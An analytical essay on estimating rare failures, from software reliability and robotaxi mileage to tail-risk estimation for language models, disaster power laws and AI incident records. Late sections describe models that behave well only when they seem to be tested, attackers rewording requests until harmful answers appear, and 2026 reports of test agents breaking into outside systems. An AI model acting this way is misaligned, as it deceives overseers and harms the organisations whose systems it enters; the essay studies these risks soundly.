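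Regulators have dealt with this in different ways. Littlewood and Strigini quote aviation guidance that sets no numerical limit on software errors, because no available method could show with enough confidence that a program met one. The guidance calls for good development practice instead. British nuclear guidelines never allowed a claim that safety software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate systems.

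In their 2011 article, they found the basic difficulty unchanged and some requirements stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for the Sizewell B reactor two decades earlier. But the two authors rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed limit on what anyone could demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and a small program that runs rarely is easier to test than an air traffic control network. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) likewise argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. The case against testing is strongest for systems that must almost never fail and run constantly. Some statistical methods try to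 estimate rates lower than direct testing can reach, but they require further assumptions.

### Driverless cars and 275 million miles

Road deaths are common enough that the rate for human drivers is well measured, which makes driving a good test of how much evidence a safety claim needs. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

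The figure is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to record about 96 deaths to estimate its death rate to within 20%, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If driverless cars were 20% safer than human drivers, they would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

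Ten years later, Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has driven about the mileage in the first calculation. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It had added 50 million of those miles in three months, so it has presumably passed 275 million since.

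Those miles did include a death, however. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a 2026 article on Tucson.com, describes one fatal crash in the federal reports for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car hit the rider and drove off. Although few people would blame the Waymo, the human rate of 1.09 includes deaths of every kind, so a fair comparison would have to either count this death or leave similar ones out of the human figure.

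Suppose it was the only death in the 271 million miles. The observed rate would be 0.37 per 100 million miles, about a third of the human rate in 2013. But with one event, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.7, and the 95% upper bound is 1.75, well above the human rate. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so the observed rate would mean 11,000 deaths a year and the upper bound 52,000, compared with 32,719 actual road deaths in 2013. Clubic reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

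The evidence on injuries is much stronger. By Waymo's own count, its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes. That implies about three crashes where the company's benchmark predicted 58. Allowing only for chance, a count of three is consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from 85% to 99%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, provides some independent support. It studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles, and TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that it found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

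Deaths would have fallen by a similar proportion if the same share of serious crashes were fatal for Waymo as for people. But a rare software fault that caused unusually deadly crashes would raise Waymo's share, and 271 million miles might be too few to reveal it.

The comparison also leaves out motorways and covers cities where it hardly ever snows, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*. The mileage goes back to 2019, so it adds up several generations of software as if they were one system. The RAND calculation assumes an unchanging system used in an unchanging way, as Strigini points out in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. David Harkey, the institute's president, welcomed the results at this limited scale, but Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports his warning that current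 data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### When the detector is sometimes wrong

People can agree on whether someone has died in a crash, but many other rare events are counted using a test or software that makes mistakes. If the event is rare enough, the mistakes can outnumber the events. Specificity is the share of people without a condition whom a test correctly clears, so a test with a specificity of 99% wrongly flags 1% of them. Recall is the share of people with the condition whom the test catches.

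In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a team led from Stanford University tested residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus and concluded that far more people had been infected than the official count. Only a small percentage of the sample had tested positive, and statisticians objected that false positives might explain many of those results, perhaps all of them. If 2% of a sample tests positive and the test's specificity is 99%, about half of the positives are false. If the specificity is 98%, they could all be false. A laboratory that checks its test on 300 samples without antibodies and gets no false positives has shown, by the rule of three, only that the specificity is above 99%.

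OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The estimate for possible signs of psychosis or mania was 0.07%. OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly, and that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

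A footnote explains that the company accepts some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. In a million people, 100 would have the disease, and a test that caught all of them with 99.9% specificity would also flag about 1,000 healthy people.

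If an analyst knows how accurate a detector is, the true share of cases follows from the share it flags:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

where the false-positive rate is one minus the specificity. Take a hypothetical 800 million weekly users. If a detector flags 0.15% of them, that is 1.2 million people. Assume it misses nobody:

| Specificity | People wrongly flagged | True cases |
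|---|---|---|
| 99.85% | 1,200,000 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 800,000 | 400,000 |
| 99.95% | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| 99.99% | 80,000 | 1,120,000 |

Raising the assumed specificity from 99.9% to 99.95% doubles the estimated number of true cases. That difference is one false alarm per 2,000 users without suicidal plans, so it is hard to measure. In a test on 6,000 such users, we would expect six false alarms at the lower specificity and three at the higher one, but chance could easily produce either count at either specificity. The tester would also have to be sure that none of the 6,000 had suicidal plans.

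Missed cases would raise the estimate. At a specificity of 99.9%, a detector that catches only half of the true cases would imply about 800,000 of them rather than 400,000. Because the numbers of false positives and missed cases are both unknown, the two errors could cancel out or could leave the published figure wrong by a large factor in either direction. The psychosis and mania figure is even more sensitive to false positives. Only 0.07% of users were flagged, so at a specificity of 99.93% they could all be false alarms.

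It also matters whether the detector classifies users or messages. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless message in 50,000, and a typical user sends 50 messages a week. It will wrongly flag about one user in 1,000 each week, so a per-message specificity of 99.998% becomes a per-user specificity of 99.9%. OpenAI does not appear to have published its detector's specificity per message or per user. Its percentages may be close to the truth, but an outsider can't tell how many of the flagged users are real cases.

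Even a perfect count would measure how common distress is among ChatGPT's users, not how much harm ChatGPT causes. Many of these people would have been suicidal or psychotic even if they had never used it, and some may have got help because of it. An estimate of harm would need a comparison with similar people who don't use ChatGPT, or at least evidence of how its replies changed what users did.

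OpenAI used automated grading to test its new model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and found that the model's replies met the company's standards 91% of the time. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were highly likely to produce bad replies, and says that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Multiplying the other 9% by the 1.2 million flagged users, which gives 108,000, would therefore be the wrong way to estimate how many people receive a bad reply each week.

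## Can an AI model's rarest failures be estimated from tests too small to contain them?

A test of 1,000 questions will probably contain no example of a failure that happens once in a million uses, and by the rule of three, a test with no failures shows only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. But testers can learn more from a language model than whether it passed or failed each question. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every possible token and then drawing one at random according to those probabilities. A tester can ask the same question thousands of times and count the bad answers. A tester who can read the probabilities can also multiply those of the tokens in a sentence to find the chance that the model will produce it, even if it never has.

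The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* is an earlier statement of the problem. It describes a hypothetical AI engineering assistant that must never suggest something catastrophic. Testers usually look for an input that makes such a system fail, but if failures are rare enough, even billions of samples may not contain one. The center wants to estimate the probability of failure from the model's structure, without finding a failing input. In its example, a model fails only if 20 internal features are active at once. If each is independently active for one input in 100, the chance of failure is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40.

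That figure depends on the features being independent, just as the estimates for three versions of a program depended on independence. If the 20 features were always active together, the chance would be one in 100. The center has proposed more careful methods for modeling a network's internal activity, but acknowledges that they had not outperformed importance sampling, an older statistical method, in its experiments.

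### Extending a line beyond the data

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with what they call a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A thousand queries may all get harmless answers on the first try, yet one of them may have a one-in-1,000 chance of a harmful answer and another a one-in-a-billion chance. These differences contain information about how high the highest elicitation probability among a million queries might be.

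The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For each of the ten highest scores in the test, it then computes the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Finally, it fits a straight line to those ten points and extends it to shares too small to appear in the test, such as one query in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution, and the type called Gumbel makes the tail of such a plot straight. Jones and colleagues gave a heuristic argument, not a proof, that elicitation probabilities belong to this type, and then checked the forecasts. A straight line also never levels off, so the forecast chance for the worst query approaches 100% as the number of queries grows.

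For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, the researchers generated 100,000 queries, used between 100 and 1,000 of them as the test, and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The straight-line forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a lognormal curve to all the test data, was off by a factor of about 250. The straight-line forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

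Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of 3,000. A typical forecast was therefore much closer to the truth than the average error suggests. Forecasts also improved with more test data. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude at every deployment size and did not clearly grow with deployment size.

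Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence, because calculating that takes little compute. A smaller experiment sampled real answers and checked them for a keyword. Its average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5, but the probabilities had to be large enough to show up in a few hundred samples.

The simulated deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extrapolating over six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues think this needs "only slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic plot, but even on that plot it is twice the distance they were able to check.

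### How the slope changes a forecast for a billion queries

Take an invented example in which the fitted line says that one query in 1,000 has at least a one-in-1,000 chance of eliciting the behaviour. How many of a billion queries will elicit it at least half the time? A one-in-1,000 chance has a score of −1.93 and an even chance has a score of 0.37, which is 2.3 higher. Since 2.3 is the natural logarithm of ten, each unit of slope makes such queries ten times rarer. (The line slopes downwards, and I leave out the minus sign.)

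| Slope | Queries in a billion that elicit the behaviour at least half the time | Chance for the single worst query | Expected bad answers from the riskiest thousandth of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 80% | 9,600 |
| 5 | 10 | 65% | 6,200 |
| 6 | 1 | 50% | 4,600 |

With a slope of 5, a 20% error in either direction changes the number of reliably dangerous queries by a factor of ten. Ten data points can't determine the slope that closely, since even an efficient estimate has a standard error of about a third of its value. Changing the slope by that much in either direction gives estimates from 0.2 to 470 such queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to the particular queries in the test and suggest adding estimates of uncertainty.

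The expected number of bad answers changes much less, because most of them come from queries closer to those in the test. With a slope of 5, about three quarters come from queries that each have less than a 5% chance of a bad answer. This number also becomes more sensitive to the slope when failures are rarer. If one query in 1,000 had at least a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, rather than at least a one-in-1,000 chance, slopes of 4, 5 and 6 would give about 660, 240 and 100 bad answers. Estimating expected harm requires this total, but a developer worried about a query that produces a bad answer nearly every time needs the count of dangerous queries, which is far less stable.

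### Making the failure common and correcting for it

Extrapolation deals with chance in which queries arrive. Importance sampling can deal with chance in how the model answers one particular query. The tester samples from an altered version of the model that fails often, then reweights the results to find how often the original would fail. Let P(x) be the original model's probability of giving answer x, let Q(x) be the altered version's, and let h(x) be 1 for a bad answer and 0 for any other. Then

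chance of a bad answer = average of h(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

where the average is over answers from the altered version. If the original gives a bad answer once in 10,000 times and the altered version gives one half the time, 1,000 samples from the altered version will contain about 500 bad answers. In the simplest case, each is 5,000 times as likely as it was in the original, so each counts as 1/5,000. They add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 samples gives one in 10,000. A thousand samples from the original would contain no bad answers about nine times in ten.

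Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to 313 harmful requests and five openly available models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. For reference values, they sampled 10,000 answers to each request and had another AI model judge them. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, the judge found a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests with one answer per request, and to 74% with 10,000. Importance sampling matched the reference values with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and needed about 500 samples to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000.

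The reference values are weak at that level, though, because 10,000 samples would contain only about one bad answer. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that these values are noisy, and they left out requests that produced no bad answers in 10,000 samples. Their results are therefore better evidence about rates near one in 1,000 than about the rarest failures.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, checked estimates of probabilities as low as one in a billion. Measuring such a probability to within 10% by ordinary sampling would take about 100 billion samples, so they chose events whose probabilities they could find another way. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token anywhere in the output. At each step of an ordinary output, the model calculates the chance that this token comes next. Adding up these chances until the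 token appears, and averaging the totals over many outputs, gives the probability that it appears at all, even if it never does in the sample. For the rarest events, the standard error of these reference values was about 1%.

Yang and colleagues repeatedly estimated the probabilities of 60 events, each between one in ten million and one in a billion, using 128 samples per estimate. On average across the events, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. Building the altered model took another 38,400 samples for each event. Even counting these, the method needed hundreds of times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for very rare events, but it needed more than 100 times as many for one event with a probability of 0.7%.

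Importance sampling can be very inaccurate if the altered model fails in different ways from the original. Suppose 99% of the original's chance of failure comes from answers that the altered version almost never gives. The estimate will usually be about 100 times too low, and the samples will look consistent because they contain only the other 1%. Very occasionally, one of the missing answers will appear with an enormous weight and the estimate will jump. Yang and colleagues warn that you can't tell from a sample's weights whether it has missed a way of failing. They tested only two small models, the larger with about 2.6 billion parameters, and a token's appearance is much easier to define than a harmful act.

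### Splitting a rare failure into commoner steps

A third approach treats a rare event as the last in a series of less rare ones. The tester scores each sample by how close it is to failure and keeps the top 10%. The tester then makes small random changes to these samples to produce a new set, all at least as close to failure as the cut-off, and repeats the process until a large share of the samples are failures. Multiplying the shares from each step gives the probability of failure, so five steps at 10% each give one in 100,000.

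*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of samples needed for such an estimate at about 100,000, compared with ten million for ordinary sampling. Because the shares are multiplied together, their errors multiply too. If each of the five shares is 20% too high, the final estimate is 2.5 times too high. With the nine steps needed to reach one in a billion, the same error in each share makes the estimate more than five times too high.

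The score also has to measure closeness to failure. Wang and colleagues derived theirs from a network's internal representations of good and bad examples, so that an expert wouldn't have to design it. They first tested the method on a program that reads handwritten digits. A million slightly altered copies of each image gave a reference error rate that averaged 0.403%. Their estimates averaged between 0.402% and 0.403%, while a conventional splitting method gave 0.96%. This is strong evidence of accuracy, but failures that occur once in 250 cases aren't very rare.

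For language models, the researchers estimated how often a population of users would get an answer that breaks safety rules. The estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28% in either direction, so the true error could be much larger. The failures were also rare mainly because the researchers assumed that few users were attackers. Deliberate attacks in the data succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and the researchers multiplied this rate by an assumed share of attackers among users, which could be as low as one in 1,000. If they assumed one in 1,000 and the real share were one in 10,000, the estimate would be ten times too high, and the method could not detect the error.

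Wang and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the estimate has at least a 95% chance of being less than 20 times the true value. The proof does not limit how far the estimate can fall below the true value, and underestimates are the more dangerous error in a safety test.

### How to score an estimate when the truth is tiny

Researchers often judge estimates by squared error, the square of the difference between the estimate and the truth. Suppose two events have true probabilities of one in 100,000 and one in a billion. One method estimates the rarer event's probability exactly but overestimates the more common one's by 10%. Another estimates the more common event's probability exactly but gives zero for the rarer one. The first method's total squared error is 10^−12 and the second's is 10^−18, so the second scores a million times better even though it missed the rarer event.

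Squared error is misleading for very small probabilities because, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) explain in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, the squared error for a given percentage error shrinks with the square of the true probability. The absolute difference between forecast and truth is misleading for the same reason. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the worst query were wrong by a factor of 50 on average, yet the average absolute difference was below 0.02.

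Dividing the error by the true probability before squaring it makes common and rare events comparable, but it still barely penalises underestimates. Two alternatives work with ratios. Log error counts the orders of magnitude between the estimate and the truth, and the Itakura–Saito loss is

truth/estimate − ln(truth/estimate) − 1

| Measure | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate of zero |
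|---|---|---|---|
| Relative squared error | 0.81 | 81 | 1 |
| Log error | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 6.7 | 1.4 | infinite |

Yang and colleagues add that relative squared error can depend on a few huge overestimates that a short series of trials may miss. They instead report the log error that 95% of estimates do not exceed.

A drawback of log error is that someone unsure of the true rate minimises their average error by reporting the median of their beliefs, whereas expected harm depends on the mean. The Itakura–Saito loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that it rewards reporting the mean, but it is infinite for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu propose a family of losses that stay finite at zero and let the user choose how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates.

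How heavily underestimates count relative to overestimates can change which method performs best. One study compared its own splitting method with earlier methods on three very small models, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. When both kinds of error counted about equally, its method was best on two of the models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, an older method that tended to overestimate performed best. The reference values came from about 4.3 billion random inputs, which would contain only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event, so the comparison is least certain for the rarest events.

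### Real use, deliberate misuse and harm

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. They suggest building tests from past use or a small trial release, but people may later use the model in new ways. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of one such change by applying a correction fitted to one kind of attack to a different kind. The error rose to about 42%, then fell to 2.9% once they refitted the correction using examples of the new kind. A developer can't refit the correction for an attack that nobody has tried yet.

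Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance that a model gives a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues estimated that chance for 25 ordinary rewordings of each request. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from about one in 8 million for the original to 28% for the worst rewording. Random sampling would include such wordings only as often as ordinary users choose them, but an attacker would keep trying until one worked and then reuse it. Multiplying a rate measured on ordinary queries by the number of attackers could therefore underestimate successful misuse by several orders of magnitude.

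A model might also behave well only when it appears to be in a test. The Alignment Research Center argues that such a model would occasionally mistake a test for real use, so its chance of failing a test would be tiny but still higher than a harmless model's. Even a rough estimate of that chance could reveal the difference. A method that extrapolates from test results has no relevant data if the test inputs never resemble the conditions in which the model would misbehave. This is a reason to look for methods that don't depend on observed failures, but the center has not shown that its own can detect such a model.

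All of these methods estimate the probability of an output, not of a harm. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the chance of a particular sentence or keyword, which might contain nothing a reader couldn't find elsewhere. To estimate injuries or deaths, an analyst also needs the chance that someone acts on a bad answer, succeeds, and would have failed without it. In the example with a slope of 5, the 6,200 bad answers cause 62 harms if one in 100 leads to a harm that would not otherwise have happened, but fewer than one if the figure is one in 10,000. Sampling from the model can't show which figure is right.

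## What do past incidents say about catastrophes larger than any on record?

Records of past disasters count real deaths, which tests of an AI model's answers cannot do. But no record contains a disaster larger than its largest entry, so an analyst who wants the chance of one has to assume that the pattern among recorded events continues beyond them. For wars, terrorist attacks and epidemics, the usual assumption is a power law:

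P(X ≥ x) = (m/x)^α

X is the number of deaths in an event, m is the smallest number of deaths at which the law applies, and α is the tail index. An event ten times larger than another is 10^−α times as likely, whatever the size of the smaller event, so a lower α means a heavier tail.

An event 1,000 times larger than a recorded one is 1,000 times rarer if the index is 1.0, and about 63,000 times rarer if it is 1.6. Even a fairly long record may not show which index is right. The standard error of an estimated index is roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of events, so an estimate of 1.3 from 70 events has a 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 1.6.

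When expected harm was a simple product, every elasticity was one. Here the elasticity of the probability with respect to the index is −α × ln(1,000), or about −11 for an index of 1.6, so raising the index by 1% makes the larger event about a tenth less likely. The effect grows as the analyst extrapolates further. Readers also have to check which exponent a paper reports, because some give the exponent of the probability density, which is one higher than the tail index. Mistaking it for the tail index understates the probability of an event 1,000 times larger by a factor of 1,000.

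The essay *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* finds an index of about 1 for disasters that killed at least 1% of a population. Those that killed 1% came about twice a century, and those that killed 10% about once in five centuries. Disasters that killed 0.1% came 8 times a century, when an index of 1 would imply 20. An analyst who had only the 0.1% and 1% figures would have calculated an index of 0.6 and predicted a 10% disaster every 200 years instead of every 500. Extending the index of 1 to 100% would imply an event that kills everyone about once in 5,000 years, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly 300,000 years humans have existed.

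### The chance of an attack as large as 11 September

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked how surprising the attacks of 11 September 2001 were, given a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. They used the 2,749 deaths in New York City as the size of the event and removed it from the data. The largest remaining attack killed about 500 people. They then resampled the remaining record 10,000 times, fitted a tail distribution to each sample, and calculated the chance that at least one attack in those 40 years would kill 2,749 people or more.

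| Shape of the tail | Chance of such an attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, starting at 10 deaths | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Power law, starting point estimated from the data | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 6% to 17% |

Statistical tests could not distinguish the power law from the other two shapes, although the estimates differ by a factor of three. The extrapolation covered less than one order of magnitude, from 500 deaths to 2,749, and the shapes diverge further at higher death tolls.

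Clauset and Woodard summarise the result as 11–35% and call their conclusion highly robust. They can fairly say this of their claim that the attack was not a statistical outlier, since every version of the analysis gives such an attack a substantial chance. The estimate itself is less robust. When they fitted a separate tail for each type of weapon and combined the results, it rose to 56%, with an interval of 34% to 84%.

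They also forecast the chance of another such attack between 2012 and 2021. With 2,000 deadly attacks a year, it was 19% to 46%, depending on the shape of the tail. With 400 a year it fell to 4% to 12%, and with 10,000 it rose to 64% to 94%, so the number of attacks affected the forecast more than the shape did. Waiting for the outcome would hardly help to choose a shape, because at 2,000 attacks a year, a decade without such an attack has a probability of 54% under the power law and 81% under the lognormal.

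The paper drew several published replies. Paddock's *Editorial* (2013) reports that discussants questioned whether terrorist attacks are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) objects to predicting rare events from history alone. Clauset and Woodard accepted that the assumption of an unchanging distribution can't be strictly true over long periods, but they found a similar risk using only data from before 2001.

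The objection is stronger for much larger attacks. The paper's density exponent of 2.4 means a tail index of 1.4. Assuming 2,000 attacks a year, extending the first power law in the table to attacks that kill a million people gives one such attack about every 70,000 years. But most of the attacks behind that figure involved explosives, guns or fire, which could hardly kill a million people at once. Chemical and biological attacks have been rare at every size, so the record contains almost no information about the weapons that could kill that many.

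### How the largest epidemics set the average

The average size of an event can depend mostly on events that nobody has seen. For a model of lone attackers, Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, compared several sources for the average number of deaths in an epidemic. A review of influenza pandemics in the 20th century implied about 20 million deaths per event. Most of the other averages were between 1 million and 4.5 million, but these fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million when Righetti excluded epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

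A power law shows why so few events can matter so much. Suppose every epidemic kills at least 10,000 people, and nature sets some upper limit on how many it can kill. The average is then:

| Largest possible epidemic | Tail index 0.5 | Tail index 1.0 | Tail index 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million deaths | 1,000,000 | 92,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 billion deaths | 3,200,000 | 115,000 | 30,000 |
| 8 billion deaths | 8,900,000 | 136,000 | 30,000 |

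With an index of 1.5, the limit barely affects the average. With an index of 0.5, raising the limit from 100 million to 8 billion deaths multiplies the average by nine, even though fewer than one epidemic in 100 kills more than 100 million people. A record of 100 epidemics would have about a 40% chance of containing none that large. Without a limit, the average is infinite whenever the index is 1 or less, so an analyst using an index that low has to choose a limit, and that choice largely determines the average.

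Righetti also had to assume how long an epidemic lasts, because two of his sources appeared to measure deaths per year, not per epidemic. He chose two years. Epidemics in those sources last from one to three years, so his conversion could be wrong by up to a factor of two. He also surveyed biosecurity experts and experienced forecasters, who seemed to think that deliberate epidemics are far less likely to kill more than 100 million people than the historical distribution implies. He suggests that a virus that could kill that many people may be very hard to design.

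### Why fitted curves and forecasters disagree about extinction

The longest extrapolation is from recorded deaths to the death of everyone. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, uses yearly estimates of conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000. In the worst year, just under 1% of the world's population died, so extinction would kill a share of the population about 100 times as large. The author fitted 111 types of distribution to the deadliest tenth of the years. Across the fits, the median annual probability of extinction was zero, because most of the curves either gave it no chance or gave it a probability too small for the computer to represent. But the mean was about 0.6% a year and the 95th percentile about 5%.

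The author rejected the 5% because it would have given humanity only a one-in-28-trillion chance of surviving those 601 years. He then fitted power laws to different parts of the record. Using the worst 48% of years gave an extinction risk of about 1 in 8,000 a year. Using only the worst 32 years gave about 1 in 110 billion, because the tail falls much more steeply at the far end. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than ten million, although both came from fitting the same type of curve to the same record.

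He prefers the lower figure because the worst years are closest to the event in question, and he considers 32 of them a sufficient sample. That seems too confident, because the worst years in his data are in the first half of the 17th century, mainly because of the Thirty Years' War, and may represent only a few independent events. The death tolls for those years are also partly guesses. To correct for missing records, he multiplied the recorded deaths by more than 11, using figures that the compiler of the data described as little better than a wild guess. Without the correction, the worst years are those of the two world wars.

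Forecasts based on judgement can be much higher than estimates based on the historical record. The author understands the philosopher Toby Ord to have assumed an annual extinction risk from nuclear war of 5 in a million. The author's own estimate is about 9,000 times lower. He argues that weapons also improved between 1400 and 2000 without producing a heavier tail, and that only extraordinary evidence would justify an estimate so far from the historical record.

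Part of the disagreement is about whether the record is relevant. It includes no large exchange of nuclear weapons, so a curve fitted to it can reflect that danger only if such a war would follow the same pattern as the others. A forecaster can consider the weapons and how a war might escalate, but has no past cases to check the answer against. Righetti's survey showed that forecasters do not always give the higher number.

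The rest of the disagreement comes from how each side handles doubt about the tail. A median of zero doesn't reflect the minority of curves with substantial probabilities, while a forecaster who isn't sure which curve is right will average over them. If the fit with a risk of 1 in 8,000 gets a 4% weight and a fit with no risk gets the other 96%, the average is 5 in a million a year. That happens to equal the figure attributed to Ord, although his was for nuclear war alone. Someone who defends a risk of 1 in 110 billion has to be almost certain that the steeper curve is right.

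### What AI incident records leave out

Historians can study centuries of deaths, whereas public databases of AI incidents consist mostly of news reports. The number of reported incidents may rise because AI systems are doing more harm per use, because more people are using them, or because journalists are paying more attention. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) try to separate these explanations by estimating harm and exposure independently and comparing how each changes between two periods.

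One scheme grades the evidence for each estimate in four tiers. At tier 1, the analyst takes the number from an authoritative source, such as official crash filings. At tier 2, the analyst combines several partial sources, and at tier 3, the analyst uses a plausible range from experts. If that range spans more than two orders of magnitude, or the experts can't agree, the estimate goes to tier 4 and the analyst gives no number. By this standard, nobody should publish an annual extinction risk based on the conflict data.

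Their main example is conversations in which American users seek support about suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encourages it or fails to discourage it. After they removed duplicates and general stories, one of the two databases contained one case for 2024 and three for 2025. They estimated the true number of such conversations at 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, using OpenAI's published percentages and figures on chatbot use. The comparison is not exact, because the recorded cases mostly involved physical harm, but it suggests that little of this behaviour reaches the news.

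Those totals are probably far too high, because Mengesha and colleagues applied the share of bad replies in OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests to all conversations about suicide. The trend is more reliable, provided the totals are similarly exaggerated in both years. The team estimates that relevant conversations tripled while harmful ones rose by a factor of 1.7, so harm per conversation fell by almost half. Even then, their simulation gave only a 59% probability that exposure is growing while harm per use is not.

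The example also shows how quickly an incident rate can go out of date. The estimated share of bad replies was 60% until July 2025 and had fallen to 8% by October. A rate averaged over those years would not accurately describe either the old system or the new one.

Deliberate misuse is harder to monitor because attackers don't report what they attempt, and failed attacks seldom appear in any record. Mengesha and colleagues applied the framework to cyberattacks and deepfake scams but could not classify either trend.

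Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, address harms that have never happened. They warn against the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. Nobody can estimate the likelihood or cost of an event that nobody has imagined, so they propose that teams of writers regularly produce detailed scenarios of catastrophe. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, would then estimate how likely each scenario is and how much it would cost.

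The United States does something similar for terrorism. In a 2024 exercise, the government described a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta and asked insurers to estimate their losses. This is good evidence that underwriters can work with events outside their experience, but the government didn't ask them how likely the bombing was. For AI catastrophes, the probability may be more uncertain than the losses. Carpenter and colleagues use a mathematical model to argue that their process would give better estimates than the record of past events. Writing scenarios can fill gaps in the list of possible harms, but the probabilities would still be expert judgement.

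### The agent incidents of 2026

Engineers often study precursors, which are smaller failures that could have been the first step towards a disaster. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had accessed real computer systems without authorisation. Gold (2026), in *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers*, reported OpenAI's admission in July that models it was testing had entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three incidents, each involving a different organisation. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five cases disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in July and August, so Meta must account for one.

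More cases came to light in September. The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing* describes a January incident that Anthropic had missed in its first review, and another in which OpenAI agents took over a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI had not disclosed the takeover until Reuters reported it. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports that an agent accessed non-public Australian government files. The government was still investigating.

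That brings the total to at least eight cases made public in the first nine months of the year, a rate of 10.7 a year. If cases occur independently and at a steady rate, the 95% interval is 4.6 to 21 a year. Without the Australian case, it is 3.8 to 19.

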